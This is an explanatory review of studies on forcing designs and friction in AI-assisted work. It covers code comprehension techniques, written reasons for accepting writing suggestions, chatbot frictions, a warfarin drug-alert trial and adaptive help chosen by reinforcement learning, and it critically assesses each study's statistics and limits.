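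A design that asks people to explain or justify AI output before using it may aim to catch errors in that output or to help people learn skills they can later use without AI. It can achieve either aim without the other. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) notes that a student may describe what a program should do, insert the generated code and confirm with automated tests that it works, without understanding the code in much detail. The tests catch errors, but the student may learn little.

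### Engaging with code before using it

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, developed seven techniques that novice programmers had to complete before using AI-written code. Three of them make people work through the logic of the code:

- In "explain before usage", the software shows the code, highlights an important part and asks a short question about it. A language model scores the answer from 0 to 5 and gives feedback. There are three to five questions.
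- In "trace and predict", the user steps through the program as it runs on a sample input. At certain lines the software stops and asks what value a variable will have next.
- In "lead and reveal", the code stays hidden. The user answers multiple-choice questions about what each step should do, and each right answer reveals the matching line.

Users get up to three attempts at each question, so nobody gets stuck, but they can also get through by guessing. In the other four techniques, people retyped the code, put scrambled lines in order, repaired planted errors or wrote the code from an outline.

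The first experiment involved 82 students from a university course on data structures. The researchers divided them into eight groups of 10 or 11 with similar scores on a preliminary test. Seven groups each used one technique, and a baseline group received the code and an explanation immediately. Everyone solved four programming tasks with code that GPT-4 had written, then two similar tasks without AI.

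The second experiment compared the baseline with revised versions of two techniques. In lead-and-reveal, students now wrote short answers. In trace-and-predict, they worked through longer blocks of code and also explained them, an idea taken from explain-before-usage. Each of the 42 students used all three interfaces on different topics, then filled in missing lines in two programs per topic without AI.

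| | Baseline | Lead and reveal | Trace and predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: score without AI (0 to 100) | 31.5 | 58.3 | 54.1 |
| Second study: score without AI (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Second study: minutes spent on the AI-assisted task | 7.8 | 14.3 | 20.9 |
| Second study: task load (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| Second study: correlation between confidence and score | .16 | .26 | .15 |

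Neither experiment found a significant gain in unaided performance. In the first, lead and reveal scored about 27 points above the baseline (p = .058), but the groups were so small that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to more than 50 points. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had also set a stricter significance threshold of .007 because they made seven comparisons. In the second experiment, lead and reveal came last. A 27-point gain would have been noticeable there, although the students had less practice with each technique and took a different kind of test.

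The paper nevertheless describes lead and reveal as the most effective technique, partly because it seemed to give students a more accurate view of their own ability. After each main task in the second experiment, students rated their confidence that they could write similar code alone. These ratings correlated significantly with their later scores only after lead and reveal (r = .26, p = .017). But the reported p-values fit a sample of 84, which suggests that the analysis counted each student's two tests as if they came from different people. With 42 people, the same correlation would have a p-value of about .10. The paper also doesn't test whether .26 differs from .16, and a difference that small could easily be chance. A correlation also doesn't show whether students were overconfident, because confidence and scores would still be perfectly correlated if everyone overestimated their ability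 by the same amount.

The evidence on effort is firmer. Lead and reveal took 82% longer than the baseline, but students did not report a higher task load. Trace and predict took more than two and a half times as long as the baseline, and students found it more demanding even though they answered its questions more accurately (76% against 58%).

Neither study shows whether the techniques help people catch mistakes, because the researchers assumed that the AI's code was correct. In the first experiment, students ran the code only 0.6 times on average after finishing trace and predict, compared with 3.9 times in the baseline group. The researchers suggest this was because students had already seen it run. But a program can work on one sample input and fail on others, so fewer runs could mean fewer chances to notice an error.

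### Giving a reason for each writing suggestion

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, did measure whether people rejected bad suggestions. Students in a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The researchers checked 152 of the suggestions, and 147 were sound or flawed as intended.

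The main comparison covers 129 students, randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. The other 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Instructors did not tell students to look for mistakes, although students saw an on-screen note that AI content can include them.

| | Click only | Click and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
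| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |

Writing a reason reduced overreliance by 24 percentage points, significantly so for each of the four flawed suggestions, and underreliance did not rise. If students had only become warier, they would have accepted about 60% of the sound suggestions under the signal detection model from the first section, but they accepted 86%. They therefore became much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and this gain was clearer than the one the forcing designs produced in the meal experiment.

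Having to click on every suggestion apparently made no difference by itself. In a third group, 62 students could accept all suggestions at once, as in many commercial tools, and 32% accepted them all, almost the same share as in the click-only group. A software fault made this group's data on individual suggestions unusable, leaving only the overall figure.

Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 seconds without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. Half of the suggestions were flawed, which Tao and colleagues acknowledge is far more than current models would produce. If only five in 100 were flawed and the same rates held, giving reasons for all 100 would take about 37 extra minutes and stop one more flawed suggestion, which may be worthwhile for a thesis but hardly for an email.

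### What the reasons contained

Students' decisions improved, but their written reasons were often weak. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague endorsement such as "it's reasonable". Others applied a general rule without checking whether it fitted their own proposal. One wrote "extra evidence always nice" about a theory that the AI had invented or misapplied. Some repeated the AI's claim that a change would improve the flow or structure.

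Students who rejected a flawed suggestion did not always see what was wrong with it. The table shows how many of the 64 students named the flaw and how many gave the most common other reason.

| Flaw | What the AI suggested | Named the flaw | Most common other reason for rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | An invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references | 14 | 24 said the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it |
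| Lost context | A data source unrelated to the proposal | 20 | 16 said it was unnecessary |
| Invalid inference | An illogical interpretation of possible results | 22 | 8 said it was unnecessary |
| Wrong genre | Moving the main hypothesis behind a long background section | 9 | 12 said it was unnecessary |

The genre row includes only students who referred to the conventions of a proposal. Another eight made nearly the same point by saying that the structure did not suit the task.

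Students could find the illogical interpretation by reading carefully, but detecting the fabricated theory required outside knowledge or a search. Only about a third of those who rejected the theory questioned whether it was true. Eighteen students rejected it solely because it didn't suit their argument. They were right to reject it, but the same reasoning would lead them to reject a real theory that challenged their view, and a good proposal should discuss such theories.

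It is unclear why asking for reasons worked so well when so many of the reasons were superficial. Students may have noticed that they had no good reason to accept a suggestion, changed their minds and then written something brief, in which case the text would be a poor record of their thinking. They may also have read more carefully because the task took longer, or taken the request for reasons as a hint that some suggestions were bad.

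Tao and colleagues conclude that having to articulate a reason produced the effect, but they concede that their design can't separate this from the extra time and effort. Acceptance of sound suggestions held steady, which is evidence against students becoming more suspicious in general but doesn't rule out more careful reading. They propose a comparison group of students who write something equally long that doesn't involve evaluating the suggestion.

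The result also comes from a single ungraded activity in one course. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment on manipulative chatbots, requiring participants to write a response to each warning brought no clear benefit. Tao and colleagues did not assess the revised proposals or the students' later writing, so their study shows that students made better decisions about suggestions, but not whether they wrote better or learned more.

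### When people combine their answer with the AI's

Students in the writing experiment had to accept or reject each suggestion as a whole. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) examined what people do when they can also edit the AI's text. Thirty-four employees of the researchers' company wrote answers to eight questions on topics such as leave and travel, to help train a customer-support model. For each question, they had a reference document averaging about 555 words and an answer from either Flan-T5-XXL, an older language model, or a version of it trained for the task. Four of the eight AI answers were hallucinations, which sounded relevant but had no support in the document.

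Each participant used one of three forcing designs on half of the tasks:

- "Read first" showed the reference document before the rest of the task.
- "Highlight" coloured the sentences in the document that most resembled the AI's answer.
- "Formulate" required people to write their own answer before seeing the AI's.

The researchers scored the final answers on six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness to the document, accuracy and completeness. The average score was 5.77 when the AI's answer was sound and 4.34 when it was hallucinated. None of the designs significantly reduced this drop.

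However, there was little overreliance to reduce. Participants used some of the AI's text in 92% of tasks with a sound answer but only 13% of tasks with a hallucinated one. Their instructions were to check the AI against the document, which was on the screen. The experiment also had only about 11 people per design, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

Some participants added the AI's wrong answer to their own correct one. In one task, the AI's answer was that employees could use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel booking. One participant's final answer included this claim, followed by the correct instruction to pay with a personal card. According to the abstract, people often combined answers this way, but the reported rates imply that only about 18 answers in the whole study used any hallucinated text. Even so, the behaviour shows a weakness of commit-first designs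 for writing, because writers can keep two conflicting paragraphs instead of having to choose one, as a doctor must with conflicting diagnoses.

Writing first didn't always protect people's own judgement either. One person in the formulate group first said they did not have the requested information, then replaced that statement with the AI's unsupported claim about losing benefits.

One participant complained that the highlighting nearly always missed the passage containing the answer. A sentence can resemble a hallucination without supporting it, and the sentence that contradicts it may use quite different words.

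Ashktorab and colleagues also report that people who underrelied on the AI wrote better answers than those who overrelied. That comparison is unreliable because it classifies 19 of the 34 people as never using a sound AI answer, which is impossible if people used 92% of the sound answers.

### Prompts that software can check

Software that requires a written reason but accepts any text can confirm only that the user typed something. Some students in the writing experiment gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. A minimum length doesn't solve this. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) required prompts of at least 20 words but found the rule so easy to bypass that they added a check for repeated text.

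A prediction is different because the software can check it. If someone predicts that a variable will be 12 and the program produces 15, they learn at once that they have misread the code. But checking a prediction doesn't show that the code does what the user needs. Suppose the shopkeeper from the first section asks an AI for a small pricing program and gets one that multiplies the cost by 1.2. The table compares three prompts she might have to answer before using it.

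| Prompt | Her answer | What the software can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Why do you accept this program? | "It adds my 20% profit" | She typed something |
| What price will it give for a lamp that costs €80? | €96 | She understands the calculation |
| Name an item you have already priced correctly. What were its cost and price? | A vase, €40 and €50 | The program is wrong, because it gives €48 |

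Her prediction of €96 is correct, although the price is too low. Trace and predict checks the user's understanding of the code against the code itself. This suits learning from a correct program, but a user can trace a wrong program perfectly. To expose the mistake, the software has to compare the program's result with something the user knows independently, as programmers routinely do when they write test cases.

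Marking the user's answers against the AI's solution can even do harm if that solution is wrong. In lead and reveal, the software might ask her what to take 20% of. If it marked her answer against the faulty program, it would reject the correct answer, "the selling price", and lead her towards "the cost". One student who used this technique in the first coding experiment described "constantly guessing what the AI was doing". Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that wrong code would make such exercises less valuable, and suggest that the software run tests first and involve the user only if the code passes.

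In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), learners must explain the causal logic of AI-written code to the system in their own words before they can accept it. The paper claims that this restores understanding without a significant loss of productivity. Even if it does, a learner can accurately explain code that solves the wrong problem. A language model can grade free-text explanations, but it may make the same mistake that is in the code.

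Software could also check the answers to some prompts about writing. A tool could require a student who wants to add a theory to supply a working link to the cited article, which would be impossible if the article didn't exist. It could require an employee answering a question about benefits to select the sentence in the document that supports the answer. Software can confirm that the link works or that the sentence is in the document, but a person may still have to judge whether the source supports the claim. The experiments did not test either prompt, and neither would reveal that a proposal has the wrong structure for its genre.

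When the aim is to learn, a prompt can be useful even if the user finds no error. *Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (2025) recommends that instructors require students to answer comprehension questions about AI-written code before copying it. *Flowcode* (2026) describes a programming environment for creative computing. Its designers removed the copy button and left blanks in the generated code after seeing users skip the explanations. One user said that the missing button made them read the code line by line. This comment is encouraging, but students in the coding experiments also liked the guidance from lead and reveal, and the second experiment found no improvement in their unaided scores. The earlier finding that people learned about nutrition from explanations without recommendations is better evidence that having to reach one's own conclusion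 can help people learn.

Checkable prompts still depend on what the user knows. The shopkeeper can tell that the program is faulty because she already has a vase with the right price. Someone opening a first shop has no such example and could answer only the first two prompts. Tao and colleagues raise a similar concern about written reasons, because some students who caught the fabricated theory did so because they already knew the research on learning. They warn that forcing of this kind may mostly help people who are well prepared.

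## Forcing designs in everyday use: annoyance, workarounds and abandonment

A forcing design can't help people who have stopped using it. Most of the experiments described so far paid people to finish, so they leave out ordinary users' option to switch to another chatbot or do without one.

### Six frictions in a chatbot

The August 2026 study by Chen and Gero gives the closest look at how people react when a chatbot becomes harder to use. It tested six "frictions", a broader term than forcing designs because it covers any constraint that deliberately adds effort. Each friction applied to every turn of the conversation and used one of three mechanisms:

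- **Eliciting a contribution.** In "long prompt", users had to write at least 20 words, and the reply was at most about half as long as the prompt. In "draft first", they wrote a tentative answer, which the model then commented on and extended.
- **Restricting access.** In "held keys", the reply stayed blurred unless the user held down 1, 2, 9 and 0 together. In "timed view", it appeared for 15 seconds at a time, and users couldn't copy it.
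- **Reshaping the output.** In "one sentence", each reply was a single sentence. In "questions only", the model never gave an answer and replied with questions that challenged the user's premises.

Twenty-four people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. They used each friction for one paragraph, an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot for another, and no AI for another. After an interview and 50 arithmetic problems to clear their short-term memory, they tried to reproduce what they had written. The first two columns of the table show increases over the ordinary chatbot on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

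| | Added workload | Added frustration | Sense of ownership (1 to 5) | Recall of own text (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | – | – | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| Long prompt | 5.73 | 7.58 | 3.92 | 0.61 |
| Draft first | 2.13 | 2.29 | 3.04 | 0.45 |
| Held keys | 4.55 | 5.74 | 3.00 | 0.61 |
| Timed view | 5.65 | 7.54 | 3.21 | 0.67 |
| One sentence | 4.56 | 5.83 | 3.38 | 0.59 |
| Questions only | 5.59 | 6.54 | 4.25 | 0.78 |
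| No AI | 3.44 | 1.71 | 4.71 | 0.88 |

Every friction made people feel more ownership of their text, and all except "draft first" significantly improved their recall of it. But people who wrote without AI (last row) felt the most ownership and remembered the most, and they reported a lower workload than with five of the six frictions. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, about 4.5 minutes without AI, and between about 5.2 and 6.6 minutes with the frictions, so someone facing a friction and free to choose would have saved time by writing without AI.

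The comparison is somewhat biased against the frictions, because the topics required no outside knowledge and people could manage without help. The AI might also have improved the arguments, but Chen and Gero didn't grade the paragraphs. They also didn't measure whether anyone accepted a wrong answer, so the study shows the frictions' drawbacks but not whether they reduced overreliance.

"Draft first", a commit-first design, was the easiest friction to live with and did the least for memory. Chen and Gero suggest that once people had contributed an idea, the model still gave them fairly complete prose they could adopt without much thought.

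### Compliance, workarounds and resentment

Many participants changed how they worked. With the "one sentence" design, they sent about six prompts per paragraph instead of two, and one person asked in turn for a thesis, a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. With the designs that restricted access, people asked for shorter replies that they could take in before the text disappeared. Some of these changes reflect the involvement that designers want, but others are just ways to cope with the interface.

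Other participants got around the rules. One met the 20-word minimum by adding long strings of single letters to ordinary requests, despite a filter for repeated text. Another pasted the model's earlier replies into new prompts. The paper gives examples of such tricks but doesn't count them, so it can't show how common they were or whether they would spread as people grew used to the rules.

People were most annoyed by effort that seemed to bring no benefit. One person objected to supplying 100 words to get 50 back. Another thought the only use of the timed view "would be to frustrate" the user. A third came closest to abandonment, no longer consulting the timed replies and saying, "I just wrote it myself." Participants were told to use the chatbot, faced each friction for only one paragraph, and received a $30 gift card for a session of about an hour. All 24 completed the study, apart from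 one task that a keyboard fault prevented.

### An extra click before the answer

People had more freedom to ignore the AI in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024). One hundred Americans on Prolific answered multiple-choice questions on four subjects and could click a button to see a language model's answer, without any reasoning. The answers came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers had lowered its accuracy in two subjects to create a range of accuracy levels.

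Everyone first took a quiz with five questions per subject. In one group, people who outscored the model in a subject had to click two buttons to see each of its answers in that subject. The second button came with a question about whether they really wanted to see the prediction and a comparison of their estimated score with the model's.

| | AI's accuracy | People who got the extra click | Accuracy, ordinary group | Accuracy, extra-click group |
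|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 of 53 | 40% | 46% |
| Elementary mathematics | about 30% | 49 of 53 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 of 53 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | about 90% | none | 67% | 67% |

The extra-click group looked at the model's answers significantly less often in all four subjects. In foreign policy and mathematics, this was probably sensible, since people did better than the model. But the group also used the model less in biology, where it did far better than people and nobody had to click twice. Collins and colleagues call this a spillover effect.

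Biology is also where people most needed help. Anyone who looked at and copied all of the model's answers would have scored about 90%, but both groups averaged 67%. People were already underusing the model there, and the friction made them use it even less.

Accuracy in biology didn't fall, but the experiment could easily have missed a loss. Judging by the reported standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 points worse to 12 points better. To take invented figures, if seeing the model's answer raises a person's chance of answering a biology question correctly by 30 points, and the friction makes them skip the model's answer on 15 more questions in every 100, accuracy would fall by only 4.5 points, well within that range. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe whether people needed the model's answer or benefited from it, because they recorded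 only final answers.

The researchers offer two explanations for the spillover. The messages about mathematics and foreign policy may have led people to conclude that the model was poor in general, or may have made them more confident in themselves. Participants' estimates shifted as both explanations predict, but the shifts could be due to chance. The experiment's feedback may also have let a mistaken impression persist. People learned whether the model had been right on a question only if they had looked at its answer, so someone who stopped looking in biology would not have discovered how good it was.

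This result may be due to the message as much as the click. Some participants said they had stayed away because the message told them they were better than the AI. The same message might have worked just as well without the second button, which might have had a much smaller effect on its own.

### A drug alert that delayed treatment

An older medical trial shows that forcing can do more serious damage than it did in the two chatbot experiments, where the worst outcome was a poor paragraph or a wrong quiz answer. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert in the ordering software of two hospitals. It appeared when a clinician tried to order both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the same patient. Taking both greatly increases the risk of bleeding complications.

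The researchers called the alert a "nearly hard stop". Penn Medicine, the university's hospital system, explains that such an alert blocks the order unless the clinician confirms by a deliberately inconvenient method that the patient needs both drugs. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could either state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or phone the pharmacist. In the control group, the pharmacist phoned the prescriber, as was usual practice.

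The researchers randomised 1,981 clinicians. The alert was very effective by the trial's main measure, which was how often clinicians didn't enter the order again within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of 194 alerts in the alert group, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the control group.

The ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the alert group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* puts the delays at up to three days. Penn Medicine states that none of the patients came to harm, but Strom told HealthExec that the intervention had caused harm. The board had originally objected to the trial because it was so sure the alert would work that it thought it unethical to deny it to the control group. It let the study go ahead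 only if the researchers monitored patients' safety.

At the control group's rate, clinicians in the alert group would have given up about 26 of their 194 orders instead of 111. The alert therefore stopped about 85 extra orders and caused four known delays, or one delay for every 21 of those orders. None of these accounts reports how many bleeds the alert prevented, so they don't show whether its benefit justified the delays.

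The main measure also hid the problem, because a clinician who gave up ordering a drug that the patient needed would have counted as a success. Penn Medicine estimates that about 300 patients a year receive both drugs at its hospitals, sometimes for good reason, as with some people who have HIV. An AI experiment that counted only rejections would have the same flaw.

The trial's rates don't carry over to reasoning reviews, because drug alerts work differently. An alert challenges a decision that a person has already made, rather than one made by software. It responds to a known interaction between two drugs and contains no chain of reasoning to check. A clinician who couldn't reach the pharmacist was also stuck, whereas someone answering a question about a model's reasoning can usually continue within a minute. The trial is more like software that waits for a person's approval before it acts,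 because there too a wrongly blocked action can do harm.

### Habituation and learning modes

Strom's team wanted a stronger alert because doctors had stopped paying attention to weak ones. Penn Medicine calls this alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many warnings that they essentially ignore them. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, adds that clinicians are especially likely to ignore warnings they consider clinically unimportant. A forcing design that interrupts people over every answer from a model that is usually right would mostly interrupt them unnecessarily, so it seems likely that they would start ignoring it too.

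That is only an analogy, though. None of the AI experiments described here followed people for weeks to find out whether they kept thinking about the questions or learned to click through them. Chen and Gero cite a long-term field study of delays that appear before a phone app opens. But designers of such delays often want people to give up and put the phone down, whereas a reviewer who gives up on a forcing design and keeps using the AI loses any benefit the design offered.

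Some chat products let users turn on a form of forcing. In July 2025, OpenAI added Study Mode to ChatGPT, which takes people through a problem step by step instead of just giving the answer. Chen and Gero take this as a sign of interest in optional friction, but the existence of a learning mode alone is not evidence that people use it. They cite no figures on how many people turn it on, how long they keep it on, or how often they switch back when they get stuck, and they leave when and why people use such modes to future research.

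The nearest experimental equivalent is "questions only", which produced the best recall of any friction but nearly doubled the time people took. One participant found its questions useful for critical thinking. Another had already settled on an argument and wanted supporting material, so further questions got in the way. A third thought the questions would be good for studying but wanted to be able to turn them off when writing. A mode that users can turn off would suit all three, but students could also turn it off to meet a deadline.

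### Who puts up with friction

People who accept answers without thinking may be the first to abandon a tool that makes them think. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, saw this tension among six designers who used GPT-4o to generate ideas for student apps and services. They first saw normal text, then text with every second word hidden, then text that appeared slowly word by word, and finally cryptic metaphors instead of ideas.

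Four of the six designers found ways to work with at least some of these frictions. One sketched ideas while waiting, and another treated the metaphors as a puzzle. A third already skimmed AI text for keywords and hardly noticed the missing words. The other two resisted. One of them relied on the AI more than any other designer and had copied its ideas word for word when the text was normal. This designer was also the least willing to accept the frictions and rejected all three: "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on."

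Kocaballi and colleagues propose that people differ in "friction disposition", or how readily they treat an obstacle as an invitation to think. They link it to tolerance of ambiguity and to work habits. The two resisters had shown little tolerance of ambiguity in interviews before the tasks, which fits the idea. But six people are too few to establish a trait, and the same researchers judged both the interviews and the reactions. The 2021 meal experiment also fits the idea less well, because the people who most enjoyed thinking were the ones who lost trust in the forcing designs.

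The study is also weak evidence on fatigue. One resister gave up at the metaphors, which the researchers interpret as tiredness after earlier frictions. But everyone met the metaphors last, so the study can't rule out that the metaphors were the most annoying friction. The paper's table also lists this designer as rejecting the two earlier frictions.

If hasty users do leave first, a laboratory result will exaggerate the benefit of a design. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all users are careful and half are hasty:

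| | Wrong answers accepted, ordinary interface | Wrong answers accepted, with forcing | Keep the design when free to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| Hasty users | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Forcing cuts overreliance from 60% to 40% in an experiment that nobody can leave, but only to 53% in a product where people can drop the design and return to the ordinary interface. A company that measured only people who kept the design on would find 34% overreliance and might conclude that the design worked better than in the laboratory. To avoid this error, it would have to assign users at random and count everyone who received the design, whether or not they kept it.

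### Choosing when to force

A system might keep more of its users by interrupting them only over some answers, as the meal experiment's researchers proposed. This selective forcing can depend on the stakes, the model's uncertainty or the user's habits. Collins and colleagues added their extra click only for people who had outscored the model. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested a more ambitious version, in which software learned from earlier users what kind of help to give.

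Participants decided which of two sets of exercises would suit a fictional person, such as a cook who wants to become more flexible. A simulated AI could recommend a set with a one-line explanation, give only the explanation, wait until the participant asked for help, or offer no help. For example, it might explain that Pilates supports flexibility.

The researchers first collected decisions from 142 people who received these kinds of help in a random arrangement. They sorted the decisions into 64 situations according to the person's need for cognition, their knowledge so far, the principle that the question turned on, and whether the AI was right. Software then used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, to estimate which kind of help worked best in each situation. For immediate accuracy, the researchers told it to ignore later decisions, which reduces the method to

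Q(s, k) ← Q(s, k) + α(p − Q(s, k))

Here s is the situation, k is the kind of help, p is 1 if the person's answer was correct and 0 if not, and α sets how far each new result moves the estimate. Q(s, k) is a running average of how often people were right with that help in that situation, and the software chose the help with the highest average. The 142 people made about 3,400 decisions, about 13 for each combination of situation and help, so some of the software's choices must have been due to chance.

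Nevertheless, in an experiment with 316 people, those who received help chosen for accuracy made significantly better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. People high in need for cognition reached 75% accuracy, compared with the AI's 71%. A second experiment with 964 people confirmed the advantage over fixed help and help chosen at random. Software that optimised learning rather than accuracy helped people low in need for cognition to learn more in the first experiment, but not in the second.

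The result depends on the software being told whether the AI was right, instead of receiving an estimate of the AI's uncertainty. No real system has this information, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic. The advantage was especially large because each question had only two options, so knowing that a recommendation was wrong also revealed the right answer. The software mostly learned to show the recommendation when the AI was right and to give no help when it was wrong. The experiments therefore show that people do better when they don't see the AI's mistakes, but they barely test whether software can choose the right moment to make people think.

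The data show problems with two designs. People low in need for cognition seldom asked for help when it was available only on demand, so for them this design was close to having no AI. People who saw only an explanation made more mistakes when the AI was wrong than people who received other kinds of help, including a full recommendation. The explanation named an exercise from the AI's preferred set, so it revealed the AI's answer without stating it directly.

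### Finding the answers that need checking

A real trigger would miss some wrong answers and interrupt people over some right ones. Let h be the share of wrong answers that it flags and f the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. In the invented example from the first section, forcing lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 30 points and of right answers by 10. If the system forces people to think only about flagged answers, then:

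change in accuracy = 0.30·h·s(1 − a) − 0.10·f·(1 − s)a

As before, a is the AI's accuracy and s is the user's rate of success after rejecting an answer. With a at 95% and s at 50%, the results are:

| Trigger | Wrong answers flagged (h) | Right answers flagged (f) | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 100% | 100% | −4.0 |
| A random fifth | 20% | 20% | −0.8 |
| A moderately good detector | 60% | 10% | 0.0 |
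| A very good detector | 80% | 5% | +0.4 |
| A perfect detector | 100% | 0% | +0.8 |

Forcing improves accuracy only if the trigger flags wrong answers more than about six times as often as right ones. Even with a perfect detector, making people think about the flagged answers raises accuracy by less than a point, because they still accept 40% of them. Withholding the flagged answers would raise accuracy more.

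The model's own uncertainty is the obvious trigger for a forcing step, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models can't yet express their uncertainty reliably. Researchers have promising ways to estimate it from the probabilities of individual words or from repeated answers, but this is still harder than for earlier predictive systems.

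Systems can detect high stakes more easily than errors, so they can demand more thought about a drug dose than about a dinner recipe without knowing whether either answer is wrong. Strom's alert was selective in this way because it targeted a drug interaction that he considered one of the very few that matter. It still caused trouble because going without either drug could also be dangerous. When going ahead and holding back could both do serious harm, high stakes alone don't determine whether a system should interrupt.

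A trigger based on the user can also be wrong. Collins and colleagues used five quiz questions, which give only a rough estimate of a person's ability. Someone guessing at random among four options would outscore a model with 30% accuracy more than a third of the time, and the system would then tell them they were better than the AI. A system could instead target people who accept everything quickly, but quick acceptance may be reasonable when the model is nearly always right. Collins and colleagues also warn that if skills are unevenly distributed, some groups will face more obstacles than others.

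Users will also draw conclusions from the interruptions. In the quiz experiment, people became less willing to consult the model even in the subject where this took no extra click. Over time, users could instead start to take the absence of an interruption as a sign that the system has checked the answer. If the shopkeeper had come to expect questions about doubtful answers, and a confident model gave her its price of €96 without one, she would have one more reason to believe it.
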